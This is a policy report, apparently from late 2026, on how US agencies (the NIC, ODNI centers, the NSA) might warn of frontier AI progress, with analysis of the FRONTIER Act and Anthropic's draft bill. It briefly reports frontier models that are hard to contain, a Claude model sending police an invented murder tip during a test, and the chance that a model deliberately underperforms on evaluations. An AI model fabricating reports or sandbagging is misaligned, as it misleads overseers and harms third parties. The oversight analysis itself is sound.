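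An intelligence agency can listen to an engineer who walks in, but if its officers ask the engineer to go back for more, they have probably begun collecting intelligence on an American company without its consent. An office like CAISI would have less trouble, but one person's account would still be hard to check and harder to compare with what is happening at other companies. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) links to its report on David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports. He resigned, arguing in The Atlantic that the company's culture is broken. An official who read that would have good reason to ask OpenAI questions but could not make it answer.

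### The reporting duty of 2023

The federal government once required AI developers to report on their models before releasing them. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, very large models. The threshold was a training run of more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training process and the finished model, and the results of safety tests. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

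Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that allows the president to direct industry and gather information about it. In January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had started using the act to collect information from AI companies. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring companies to report every quarter and include training runs planned for the next six months, but it never finished the rule. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the reports after the order had operated for about a year.

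The six months' notice would have been very useful for warning. An analyst who knows that a company will start a very large training run in March can arrange to test the resulting model and can ask what the company expects it to do. A company could still have made a large advance with a run too small to report. But no publicly known voluntary arrangement gives the government nearly as much time.

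States have since filled part of the gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more ambitious state bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. One of these is California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but does not have to. California's emergency office therefore has a stronger legal claim to information about unreleased models than the Director of National Intelligence does.

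### Two proposals before Congress

Two proposals would make developers publish safety plans and reports on new models, with the confidential material going to the Commerce Department. The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. The other proposal is a discussion draft that leaked in October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the draft's 37 pages never mention Anthropic, but a company spokesperson has since confirmed the draft, according to Bot Mutiny.

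| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Training above 10^26 calculations | Training above 10^25 calculations |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours of learning of them | Report within days |
| Internal use | Summary of catastrophic risks, normally every three months | Provisions on failures of containment and on automated AI research |
| Outside assessment | At least every six months, by an evaluator that Commerce has licensed | Every 180 days, by an evaluator that registers with Commerce |
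| Whistleblowers | A confidential reporting channel, but no protection from retaliation | Legal protection |
| Who can halt a model | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |

The FRONTIER Act would give the government more reliable information about the biggest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to give an evaluator access to its records, systems and staff. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates roughly five companies qualify. The evaluator would send its findings to Commerce and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften them first. The evaluator would also have to report within seven days if a model's new abilities meant that an earlier favourable assessment no longer held. That report would be the closest thing in either proposal to a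 warning about AI progress.

Anthropic's draft bill relies more on unvetted evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. He quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Barring Commerce from setting standards conflicts with Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, in which the company wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as technology changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that the evaluator a lab picks would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the lab. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would also choose its evaluator, but from a list that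 Commerce controls.

Anthropic's draft is better for warning on one point, the risks of automated AI research. Hashim considers its ways of handling them an improvement on the House bill. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A company could truthfully report that its internal model posed little risk of such an incident without mentioning that the model had doubled the speed of the company's research.

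Both proposals would also keep the information largely within the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary for AI Security to receive the reports and would restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies of incident reports, but the bill names no intelligence agency as a recipient. The president would get an annual report, starting by January 2028, with anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. An evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. In less urgent cases, any further sharing would depend on Commerce officials taking the initiative.

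The deadlines may be looser than they look. An earlier draft of the House bill allowed 15 days for most incidents, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, so 72 hours is an improvement. But the 72 hours start only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has happened. Bot Mutiny links to an account of a Claude model that sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder during a test, an incident that Anthropic took two months to detect and report. People can also disagree about what counts as an incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, but four years later nobody had settled which incidents companies must report, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident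 without defining it.

Neither text is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act waiting in a House committee, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Bot Mutiny reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating their own bill, while Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups want the government to have a larger part in reviewing models. Anthropic has promised to revise its draft's wording on state laws. Even if Trump signed the House bill this month, Commerce would have 180 days to set up the reporting channel, and the first outside assessments would come after that.

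### Models that stay inside the company

Most of the access described so far is tied to a model release. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were hard to contain or control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

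Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 January and plans to release it on 1 July. If it offers the government 30 days' early access, officials first see the model at the start of June. By then the company's researchers may have been using it for five months, perhaps to build its successor, and a thief could have copied it at any point in that time. The FRONTIER Act's public reports would also come too late, because a developer has to publish one only when it makes a model available to outsiders.

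Officials may have known about the models in the Axios report, since both companies have testing agreements with CAISI, but no federal law required either company to tell them. A year or two ago, companies released models soon after finishing them, so a test just before release gave officials a reasonable idea of which models existed. If companies now hold back their most capable models because those are the most dangerous, pre-release tests work worst for the models the government most needs to know about.

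Better triggers would be the start of a large training run and the first internal use of the resulting model. The FRONTIER Act's quarterly summaries come closer to this, but a three-month gap may still be too long. Hashim reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, might arrive next year. If Clark is even roughly right, a company could train and start using a much stronger model between summaries.

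### The companies' case

Developers have good reasons to be wary of wider access. Their test results and training methods are valuable to competitors and foreign spies, and every office that holds copies is another place to steal them from. The Commerce Department may not be a safe choice, since Chinese hackers got into then-Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account in 2023.

Federal officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime, and the House bill would exempt outside assessments from public records requests. These protections work better against careless staff than against hackers. A more convincing reply to concerns about leaks is that a warning requires much less information than an audit. An analyst has to know that a model exists, how it scores on agreed tests and how much it speeds up research. Those figures would be valuable to a competitor, but the competitor could not build the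 model from them.

Companies also worry about what officials would do with the information. In the summer of 2026, export controls shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models after what Politico, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, described as a whirlwind of phone calls between officials and executives. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, has since argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. Mowshowitz also takes that danger seriously, but thinks a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court would be much better than the improvised one officials used.

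This objection is about the power to stop a model, which a warning agency doesn't need. Anthropic's own draft accepts that companies should report serious incidents to the Commerce Department and give evaluators access. Withholding information from officials also doesn't seem to protect anyone. Before the summer, no federal law entitled officials to regular reports on Anthropic's models, and they still acted, hurriedly.

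The complaint about cost is weaker. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics called the auditing in an earlier draft of the House bill "aggressive" and objected to its demands for data. But the heaviest duties in the current version would fall on about five very rich companies, which already have to send California much the same summaries about internal use.

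A harder worry to answer is that compulsory reports would make companies look less closely at their own models. If a lab must report any estimate it makes of how much AI speeds up its research, it has a reason not to make one. Outside evaluators could measure the speedup instead, but the FRONTIER Act does not list research speed among the things they must assess.

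## Could the National Intelligence Council or an ODNI center do it?

Even if AI companies reported everything Congress is considering requiring, someone would still have to combine their reports with foreign intelligence and take the result to the president. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) does this for other subjects. The law requires it to write judgements on behalf of all the intelligence agencies, and the official who oversees it also oversees the president's daily briefing. But it has no laboratory, sees little of what American companies do, and has lost many of its senior people since early 2025.

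### How the NIC reaches a judgement

In 1950 the CIA set up the NIC's predecessor, a board meant to give presidents the combined view of all the agencies and avoid repeating the mistakes made before Pearl Harbor. William Colby, then head of the CIA, abolished the board in 1973 and appointed specialists called national intelligence officers, each responsible for a region or a subject. They became the NIC in 1979, and Congress moved them to ODNI in 2004. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* (2011) lists 14 of these posts, including one for cyber issues and one for all of science and technology. The officers can ask any agency for analytical help and work with ODNI colleagues on what the agencies should collect.

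Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the Director appoints the NIC's members and can dismiss them at will. The NIC can also hire outside experts by contract for particular assessments, which would probably be its quickest way to get AI scientists.

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative document the NIC writes. A senior official, a military leader or the chair of a congressional committee can ask for one. The NIC can also start one itself, so it could begin an estimate on AI without waiting for a request. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* describes the process. Once the Director authorises the work, the responsible officer writes terms of reference, which define the questions, divide up the drafting and set a schedule. A lead drafter produces a text, experts at the agencies comment on it, and their representatives then meet to debate it line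 by line. The CIA's clandestine service checks the sources. Finally, the National Intelligence Board, a group of senior agency representatives chaired by the Director, approves the estimate, and it goes to the president, senior officials and Congress.

Suppose the question were whether a Chinese lab could soon automate most of its research. The officer for science and technology would have to turn that into questions the agencies could answer. NSA analysts might contribute intercepted messages, Energy Department analysts an estimate of the lab's computing power, and CIA analysts a report from someone who works there. The analysts would quite likely disagree about what the evidence meant.

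An estimate has to record such disagreements. The 2002 estimate on Iraq wrongly concluded that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding his nuclear program. In one footnote, the State Department's analysts doubted that a shipment of aluminium tubes was meant to enrich uranium. In another, the Air Force's intelligence chief disagreed that Iraq's drones were probably meant to spread biological agents. Both footnotes proved much more accurate than the main text. A presidential commission later worried that vague wording could hide that a dissenting agency knew more about the subject than the majority. This could easily happen with AI, because most of the agencies on the board have no reason to know much about how models work.

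National Intelligence Estimates can be slow to produce. Senate investigators found that a fast estimate took two to three weeks, a normal one four to eight weeks, and a long one two months or more. The agencies finished the Iraq estimate in less than three weeks, and critics blamed the hurry for some of its faults. The 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear program took 17 months. The Belfer Center's *National Intelligence Estimates* puts the normal time at several months to more than a year. If the agencies had begun an AI estimate in July 2025, when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, and taken as long as they did on Iran, it would be coming out about now. Several generations of models would have appeared while they were debating the draft.

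But the NIC can move quickly when it has to. Gregory Treverton, a former NIC chair, writes in The Fulcrum's *How a director of national intelligence helps a president stay on top* that an officer can get the agencies to agree on an answer within a few hours. In his last year as chair, the NIC produced about 700 analyses, and about 400 answered questions from the national security adviser or one of the deputies. These short papers are a better model for AI warning than the long estimates, but an officer can answer reliably in an afternoon only if analysts already follow the subject closely.

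### What a center does differently

An ODNI center has a permanent staff that works on one problem. Congress set up the National Counterterrorism Center as the government's main organisation for analysing international terrorism. At its peak it had more than 1,000 people, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026). Its staff combine all the agencies' intelligence on terrorism and help draw up plans for the whole government. A national intelligence officer tells policymakers what is likely and leaves the response to them, but a center with planning duties can also ask which department is supposed to act and whether it has done so, which would help with the last step of a warning.

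The National Counterproliferation Center, founded in 2005, may be the closer precedent for AI. Its task was to help stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the materials and technologies used to make them, so its staff had to follow science and trade as well as the plans of hostile governments. It took on biosecurity during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that she would shrink three centers, including that one, and move their core functions elsewhere in ODNI. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* gives the details, and its *Leadership* page shows which units still have a named head.

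| Unit | State in late 2026 | Possible use for AI warning |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council | Exists by law, with many senior posts recently vacated | A joint judgement from all the agencies |
| National Counterterrorism Center | Working, under an acting head | A model for an AI center |
| National Counterintelligence and Security Center | Working | Theft of models by foreign spies |
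| Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies | Working | Foreign technology and investment |
| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | Much reduced; core functions moved in 2025 | AI that helps people make weapons |
| Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Much reduced; core functions moved in 2025 | AI that finds and exploits software flaws |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Much reduced; core functions moved in 2025 | AI-generated propaganda |
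| Strategic Futures Group | Abolished in 2025 | Long-range forecasts |

Two of the three centers that Gabbard shrank covered dangers that AI companies now test their models for. ODNI argued that all three were redundant, mainly because NIC staff already watched the same subjects. A proposal for an AI center would meet the same argument, since the NIC has had an officer for science and technology. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, has also proposed limiting ODNI to 650 full-time staff, which would leave little room for a new center.

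Ricky Gill, the director of the Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, coordinates support for the government's work on investment security, helps with the administration's commercial policy and looks after the intelligence agencies' own technology needs. Despite the office's name, these duties are rather different from warning of advanced AI. Gill is a lawyer who previously handled South and Central Asia at the White House.

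### What ODNI would bring to the job

An analyst at the NIC or an ODNI center can combine evidence that other candidates see only in part. If a Chinese company's new model seems suspiciously like an American one, the explanation could come from an intercepted message, a shipment of chips, an academic paper or an FBI investigation into a break-in. Mike Casey, who used to run ODNI's counterintelligence center, told Lillis, Holmes and colleagues in *Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil* that ODNI has unique authorities to combine domestic and foreign intelligence to identify threats.

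ODNI can also get the agencies to look for missing information. Trent Maul, the Deputy Director for Mission Integration, manages the framework that ranks the agencies' priorities and chairs their main boards for collection and analysis. If an analyst realised that nobody was tracking power supplies to Chinese data centers, Maul could raise this with the agencies that own the satellites. The other candidates would have to ask ODNI or an intelligence agency to do it.

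Maul also oversees the NIC and the President's Daily Brief, the classified summary of the day's most important intelligence. A warning about AI could go from the officer who wrote it to the president through a single deputy. In most administrations the Director or a deputy briefs the president every day, though Trump took briefings only once or twice a week in his first term. CIA analysts write most of the Daily Brief's items, so the NIC would have to compete for space. The NIC could also raise warnings at meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees, since ODNI's *National Intelligence Council* page lists representing the agencies there among its core missions. An officer who attends those meetings learns what decisions are coming up and can tailor a warning to them.

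In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, proposed using these powers for emerging technologies. *Reimagining U.S. Intelligence for the AI Age*, its memo to the incoming Trump administration, recommended that the next Director have the NIC and the economic security office identify which new technologies would matter most and produce regular "net assessments", which compare American and foreign capabilities. They would brief Congress and the public on the results each year, alongside the annual report on threats to the country. The NIC's analysis would also guide collection. The CIA, the NSA, the agency that analyses satellite images and the Treasury would shift resources towards foreign technology, particularly in China, and some technology questions would move into the top two tiers of intelligence priorities.

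The proposal would help with warning by making the comparison with American labs routine, so the work wouldn't depend on someone first becoming alarmed. An annual report would be too slow by itself, but the staff who wrote it would know the subject well enough to produce a short paper between editions. The memo also called for the NIC to keep a library of the best unclassified research from companies, universities and think tanks. Its reason was that outsiders are ahead of the agencies on some technology questions, and that was certainly true of DeepSeek.

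The main difficulty is that estimates do not normally make this kind of comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains that they focus on foreign developments and "are not net assessments". This is more custom than law, since the NIC is allowed to write about American AI. But it would still need information about that AI, and the memo suggests drawing on the private sector's knowledge. An assessment that relied on published results for the United States and secret intelligence for China could conclude that China was catching up even if American companies had much better unreleased models.

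### What it lacks

The most obvious problem is a lack of technical depth. The NIC writes assessments and has no facilities for testing a model. In 2011 it listed one post for science and technology, which had to cover everything from biology to space. It may have more now, but its officers mainly coordinate the work of specialists elsewhere. ODNI's director for science and technology, Allison Curran, is a chemist by training who also serves as the intelligence agencies' chief AI officer and as a deputy director. ODNI has a research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, but Gabbard told it to shift its focus from long-term ideas to near-term problems.

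The NIC could use test results from CAISI or the NSA, as it already uses satellite images and intercepts from other agencies. But it would need enough expertise to notice when those results were misleading. If a developer's model did badly on a test of research skills, an inexperienced analyst might report that automated AI research was still far off, without asking whether the testers had given the model enough time and the right tools, or whether the model had deliberately done badly.

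Outside experts could help, but choosing them is hard. In 1976 a panel known as Team B wrote an analysis of Soviet nuclear forces to compete with the official estimate. Its members were hardliners, and scholars usually treat the episode as an example of politicisation, according to *Breaking the ONE* (2022). Many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies building it or own shares in them. A panel of such people might play down a danger from their own products, or exaggerate a Chinese advance that would justify looser rules at home. The NIC could reduce the problem by picking people who disagree and circulating their disagreements within the government, as it does when agencies disagree.

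Consensus estimates can also go wrong when the subject is new. In September 1962 the old board of estimates judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put offensive missiles in Cuba. Photographs showed the missile bases the following month. The NIC coordinated a 1995 estimate predicting terrorist attacks in the United States, but a congressional inquiry later criticised the NIC for never having written one specifically on al-Qaeda. Analysts from many agencies could make either mistake with AI. They could agree that a sudden jump was unlikely because there had never been one like it, or they could agree on a general statement that AI was advancing quickly, which no reader would dispute or act on.

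The NIC also has very little access to AI companies, since the agencies that supply its intelligence face limits on domestic collection and no law requires a developer to send ODNI anything. A center would have the same problem, and its staff would have another reason to be careful about dealing with companies. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which tracked foreign attempts to sway American opinion, dealt with social media companies. Gabbard's fact sheet gives those dealings as one reason for shrinking it and alleges that they may have served to "weaponize intelligence against Americans". Whether or not the allegation is fair, an AI center would have to talk to American technology companies much more often, and about the companies' own work, so a later Director could close it on similar grounds.

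### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

ODNI had about 2,000 staff when Trump returned to office in January 2025. By August, Director Tulsi Gabbard reported that the number had fallen by more than 500, and about 1,300 remained when she left in June 2026. Trump then made Bill Pulte, a federal housing regulator with no national security experience, acting Director for about 40 days and told him to start cutting staff.

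Pulte made the cuts in quick succession. In the first round he dismissed six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). He announced a third round on 10 July, and the fourth ended on 26 July (MeriTalk, *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*). The Washington Examiner's *Jay Clayton to take over as DNI on Monday* (2026) reports four rounds, but on 28 July, hours before the Senate voted on Clayton, Pulte announced a fifth that he called "near final" (DiMolfetta, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, 2026).

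The total is uncertain. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026) reported on data that the administration gave Congress in July. The data showed about 200 departures since 1 June, some before Pulte arrived, and put ODNI at little more than half its January 2025 size. Pulte claimed to have cut about 30 percent. Lillis and colleagues could not confirm his figure, and a spokeswoman for the committee's senior Democrat complained that he had not supplied the information needed to check it. Most of those who left in the summer returned to their home agencies, so the government still employs them.

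There is a reasonable case for a smaller ODNI. Officials in both parties thought it had grown too large, and Casey agrees about some parts of it. But the cuts fell heavily on the NIC. By late June 2026 about 20 of its people had gone, including senior officers responsible for analyzing Russia, China and Europe. Will Ruger, the deputy director who effectively led it, was on administrative leave. A US official told Lillis and colleagues in July that the NIC was "severely understaffed", and that people who once wanted a posting at ODNI now avoided it. Losing the China officers matters directly for AI, because assessing a Chinese lab requires someone who understands how such companies deal with the Communist Party and where they get their chips.

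Gabbard had already abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the NIC's long-range forecasting staff, in 2025. Its main task was a public report on global trends every four years, which would have been a natural place for a judgement on how AGI might change the world. Gabbard alleged that the group's draft of the next report broke professional standards and pushed a political agenda. Most of the NIC's estimates stay classified, so the public has little way of knowing what it has concluded about AGI.

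The counterterrorism center had come through the 2026 cuts largely intact as of late July, but it has little to do with AI. The three centers that Gabbard shrank had handed much of their work to the NIC and the office above it, and the NIC then lost the people who might have done that work.

Clayton has tried to repair some of this. In October he was returning ODNI to its traditional job of coordinating the agencies, according to a New York Times report relayed in *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026). He also scrapped a plan to turn the office of the official who oversees the daily briefing into a private dining room. By November he was asking some of the people sent back to their agencies to return, according to NBC News reporting cited in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). Those who know the NIC's methods could start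 again quickly. AI specialists would be harder to recruit because companies pay far more and candidates could reasonably wonder whether the next Director would keep the post.

### Jay Clayton's other jobs

Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later served as the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He became Director in August 2026, and in October Trump put him in charge of the administration's AI policy as head of the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported in November that he would also act as national cyber director until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies.

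This arrangement has advantages for AI warning. In July, Lillis and colleagues described the Director's post as close to irrelevant because CIA Director John Ratcliffe was already acting as Trump's main intelligence adviser. The AI job gives Clayton his own reason to see the president and the chief of staff. It also brings him news from companies through the Force's request for incident reports. As acting cyber director, he is also one of the officials the NSA director must consult before designating a covered frontier model. So for now, the person who approves national estimates should also hear when an American model with dangerous hacking abilities comes in for assessment.

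None of this access belongs to the NIC, though. Clayton has it through temporary or personal appointments, and he would lose part of it when Davies took over the cyber job. The public description of the Force does not commit him to sharing with intelligence analysts what companies tell him. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, writes that Clayton's task force is focusing on using existing law to get AI companies to behave responsibly. A company's lawyers may advise caution when the official asking questions leads the spy agencies, sets AI policy and is looking for laws to apply.

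Clayton also has an interest in what the analysts conclude. If the NIC found that the voluntary accord of September had left the government unable to see the most dangerous American models, its estimate would criticize the policy he leads, and he chairs the board that has to approve the estimate. By long custom an estimate belongs to the Director. Agency heads can argue with him and record their dissent, but they cannot outvote him. A declassified CIA paper lists keeping policymakers out of the analysis and coordination of estimates among the system's safeguards, but this does little when the Director is himself the policymaker.

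A Director with strong opinions can still keep them out of intelligence estimates. The Congressional Research Service quotes Robert Gates, deputy head of the CIA in the 1980s, as writing that Director William Casey more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with. When he was sworn in, Clayton promised that intelligence would never be "weaponized for political motives", according to ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence* (2026). But at his confirmation hearing he would say only that Joe Biden had been certified as president after the 2020 election, and avoided saying that Biden had won. This suggests that he finds it hard to contradict Trump in public, though it doesn't prove that he would soften a warning about AI.

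Clayton's recent television interviews show how the jobs of intelligence chief and administration official can blur. On 22 November, after a series of technical failures around the country, he told viewers on three networks that no foreign state was behind the outages and that Americans should expect more glitches as organisations modernised their systems. He declined to discuss reported cyberattacks on the FBI and the Agriculture Department. His account of the outages may well be right, but viewers could not easily tell whether he was giving an intelligence judgement or trying to calm people on the administration's behalf.

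### How close should analysts be to policymakers?

Intelligence officers have argued about this since the 1940s. Sherman Kent, a historian who ran the board of estimates from 1952 to 1967, thought analysts should serve policymakers but never choose for them. Griffin quotes him in *Estimating the estimators* as saying that analysts should "stand behind them with the book opened at the right page". They would remind a president of an awkward fact and, if asked, compare the options without recommending one.

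Critics thought that Kent's successors were too distant from policymakers. Colby saw an "ivory-tower mentality" in the board, which he attributed partly to its exclusion from the more sensitive diplomacy of President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger. Gates, who took over the CIA's analysis in 1982, pressed its analysts to find out what policymakers needed and write for them. Paul Wolfowitz, later deputy defense secretary, went further in 1995. He felt as able as most analysts to form an informed opinion, and he suspected that some of them used their independence to hide ignorance or political bias.

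Wolfowitz's complaint has some merit for AI. An official who speaks to the heads of AI labs every week may know more about the next generation of models than an analyst who reads intercepted messages from Beijing. An analyst who stays away from such officials also won't know what they are about to decide. If the White House is considering whether to let a company export chips, a warning about a Chinese training run is much more useful that week than a month later.

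The opposite danger is that analysts learn which answers their readers want. Casey put Gates in charge of both the NIC and the CIA's analysis, and Gates later admitted that critics were right to object to one person holding both posts. At his Senate hearings in 1991, former colleagues accused him of slanting assessments to please Casey, which he denied. Both of Gates's posts involved supervising analysts, whereas Clayton supervises the analysts and also leads the policy that their work may call into question.

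Two recent cases show what can happen when the NIC's analysts candidly report unwelcome conclusions. In 2025 they found that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the criminal gang Tren de Aragua, which contradicted Trump's legal grounds for deporting alleged members. Gabbard then dismissed the NIC's chair and vice chair. In March 2026 The Washington Post revealed a NIC report concluding that even a large American attack would probably not bring down Iran's government. By then the administration had attacked Iran, and it declined to say whether Trump had been briefed on the report beforehand, so the report may never have reached him.

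Clayton's double role would therefore probably help some AI warnings and harm others. News that a Chinese lab was about to overtake the American ones would fit the Force's aim of keeping the country ahead, and Clayton could take it straight to the president. News that an American company had lost control of a model would be much less welcome, because it would suggest that the industry could not police itself, which the administration had agreed to let it do, and might mean slowing down a company that Trump had praised. An analyst who had seen what happened after the Venezuela assessment might, without being told to, add a few more qualifications to that second warning or wait another week for better evidence.

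Separating the jobs would fix most of this. Failing that, the NIC's officer for science and technology could send AI warnings to Clayton, the national security adviser and the congressional intelligence committees at the same time, with any agency's dissent attached. The Congressional Research Service's 2011 report also discusses requiring Senate confirmation for the NIC's chair. That would make scrutiny of a political appointment more likely, but a Director could still fire the chair afterwards.

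### The NIC and the centers on the three tests

These ratings describe the NIC and the centers as they are in December 2026.

| Test | NIC | ODNI centers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | Weak. It can borrow experts and test results but would struggle to challenge them. | Weak. The two centers with the most relevant scientific subjects have shrunk, and none specialises in AI. |
| Access to AI companies | Weak. It depends on voluntary briefings and on what other agencies pass on. | Weak, though the counterintelligence center has good reason to work with companies on the theft of models. |
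| Links to policymakers | Strong on paper and fair in practice, because unwelcome assessments may not get through. | Fair. The heads answer to the Director, and only counterterrorism has a large planning role. |

The NIC's two weak ratings rule it out as the sole producer of AI warnings. It is a stronger candidate for lead coordinator, because other agencies could supply the tests and company data while the NIC supplied foreign intelligence, dissenting views and access to the president. It would first need to fill its China posts and appoint an officer to work only on AI.

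A new AI center would take longer to build, but it could eventually have the technical staff that the NIC lacks. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since by ODNI's figures the counterproliferation center cost about $29 million a year more than the reduced version that replaced it. A new center would need a legal basis that a Director could not easily undo. It would also have to recruit technical people to an office that had just lost nearly half its staff.

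## Could the NSA's AI Security Center do it?

The NSA already employs the kind of technical staff that ODNI would have to recruit. It also intercepts foreign communications, and since June 2026 its director has had the power to decide which American models hack well enough to count as covered frontier models. The AI Security Center itself has the narrower job of helping to stop people from attacking, corrupting or stealing AI systems.

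### The center's job

General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, announced the center in September 2023. An internal study had found that adversaries were moving quickly to exploit weaknesses in American and allied AI systems, and Nakasone wanted all the agency's work on AI security in one place. According to Breaking Defense, he defined that work as "protecting AI systems from learning, doing and revealing the wrong thing". For instance, a system could learn the wrong thing if someone planted false examples in its training data, or reveal the wrong thing if a user tricked it into repeating a secret.

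Nakasone considered AI security "principally a cybersecurity responsibility", so he put the center inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with defence contractors and other companies to protect their networks. The new center would use foreign intelligence to understand threats to AI, and help write best practices and evaluation methods so that the military, the intelligence agencies and their suppliers could adopt AI safely. A year later, his successor, General Timothy Haugh, described its value in much the same way, emphasising the protection of intellectual property and the defence of models, according to the Defense Department's *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*. The center's current web page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, keeps Nakasone's definition but replaces "AI" with "SI".

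The center's intended partners include companies, universities, national laboratories, other agencies and foreign governments. By September 2024 the Collaboration Center had signed up more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies. Its chief, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that she wanted a much smaller number of partnerships with the big AI developers, which she would not name. Her team would tell them which foreign governments were targeting or misusing their models, so they could stop it. The NSA would mostly be giving information to the companies under that arrangement, but a warning agency mainly needs to get information from them.

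The center and its parent agency have published several guides for engineers and managers. An NSA list of releases includes advice on developing AI systems securely (2023), deploying them (2024), protecting their training data (May 2025) and using AI in industrial machinery (December 2025). The item most like a warning is a June 2026 statement by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The agencies' leaders wrote that AI was rapidly transforming cyber risk and that they had to act swiftly.

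This work differs from forecasting AI progress. Security specialists look for ways someone could break into an existing system, while forecasters estimate what next year's systems will be able to do. The two jobs overlap, because people who protect models have to know which ones are most worth stealing, and a sudden increase in foreign hacking attempts against one lab would suggest that the lab had something new. But to forecast well, the center's staff would need other evidence, such as how fast companies are adding computing power and how much AI speeds up their research. They could learn to use it, but forecasting would be a second job on top of their security work.

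### The rest of the NSA

Most of the NSA's other sources of evidence about AI are outside the center. Other parts of the agency intercept communications, and Executive Order 14409 gives the director the power to designate models.

The agency is also reorganising. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, told staff in September 2026 that five "mission centers" would replace the existing directorates. The centers cover China, cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, combat support and global intelligence, and should be fully working by January. Matishak's sources did not know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, under which the agency's website still listed the AI Security Center in early December.

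An AI mission center with its own chief could be a better place for forecasting than the AI Security Center, and the China center would have good reason to follow Chinese labs. But Rudd's main purpose in the overhaul is to get intelligence to soldiers faster. Both he and the agency's deputy director expect the changes to "break things", and current and former officials still complain about the confusion caused by the last comparable overhaul a decade ago. The NSA could take on forecasting during such a disruption, but it would probably do it badly for the first few months.

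### What intercepts could reveal about a foreign project

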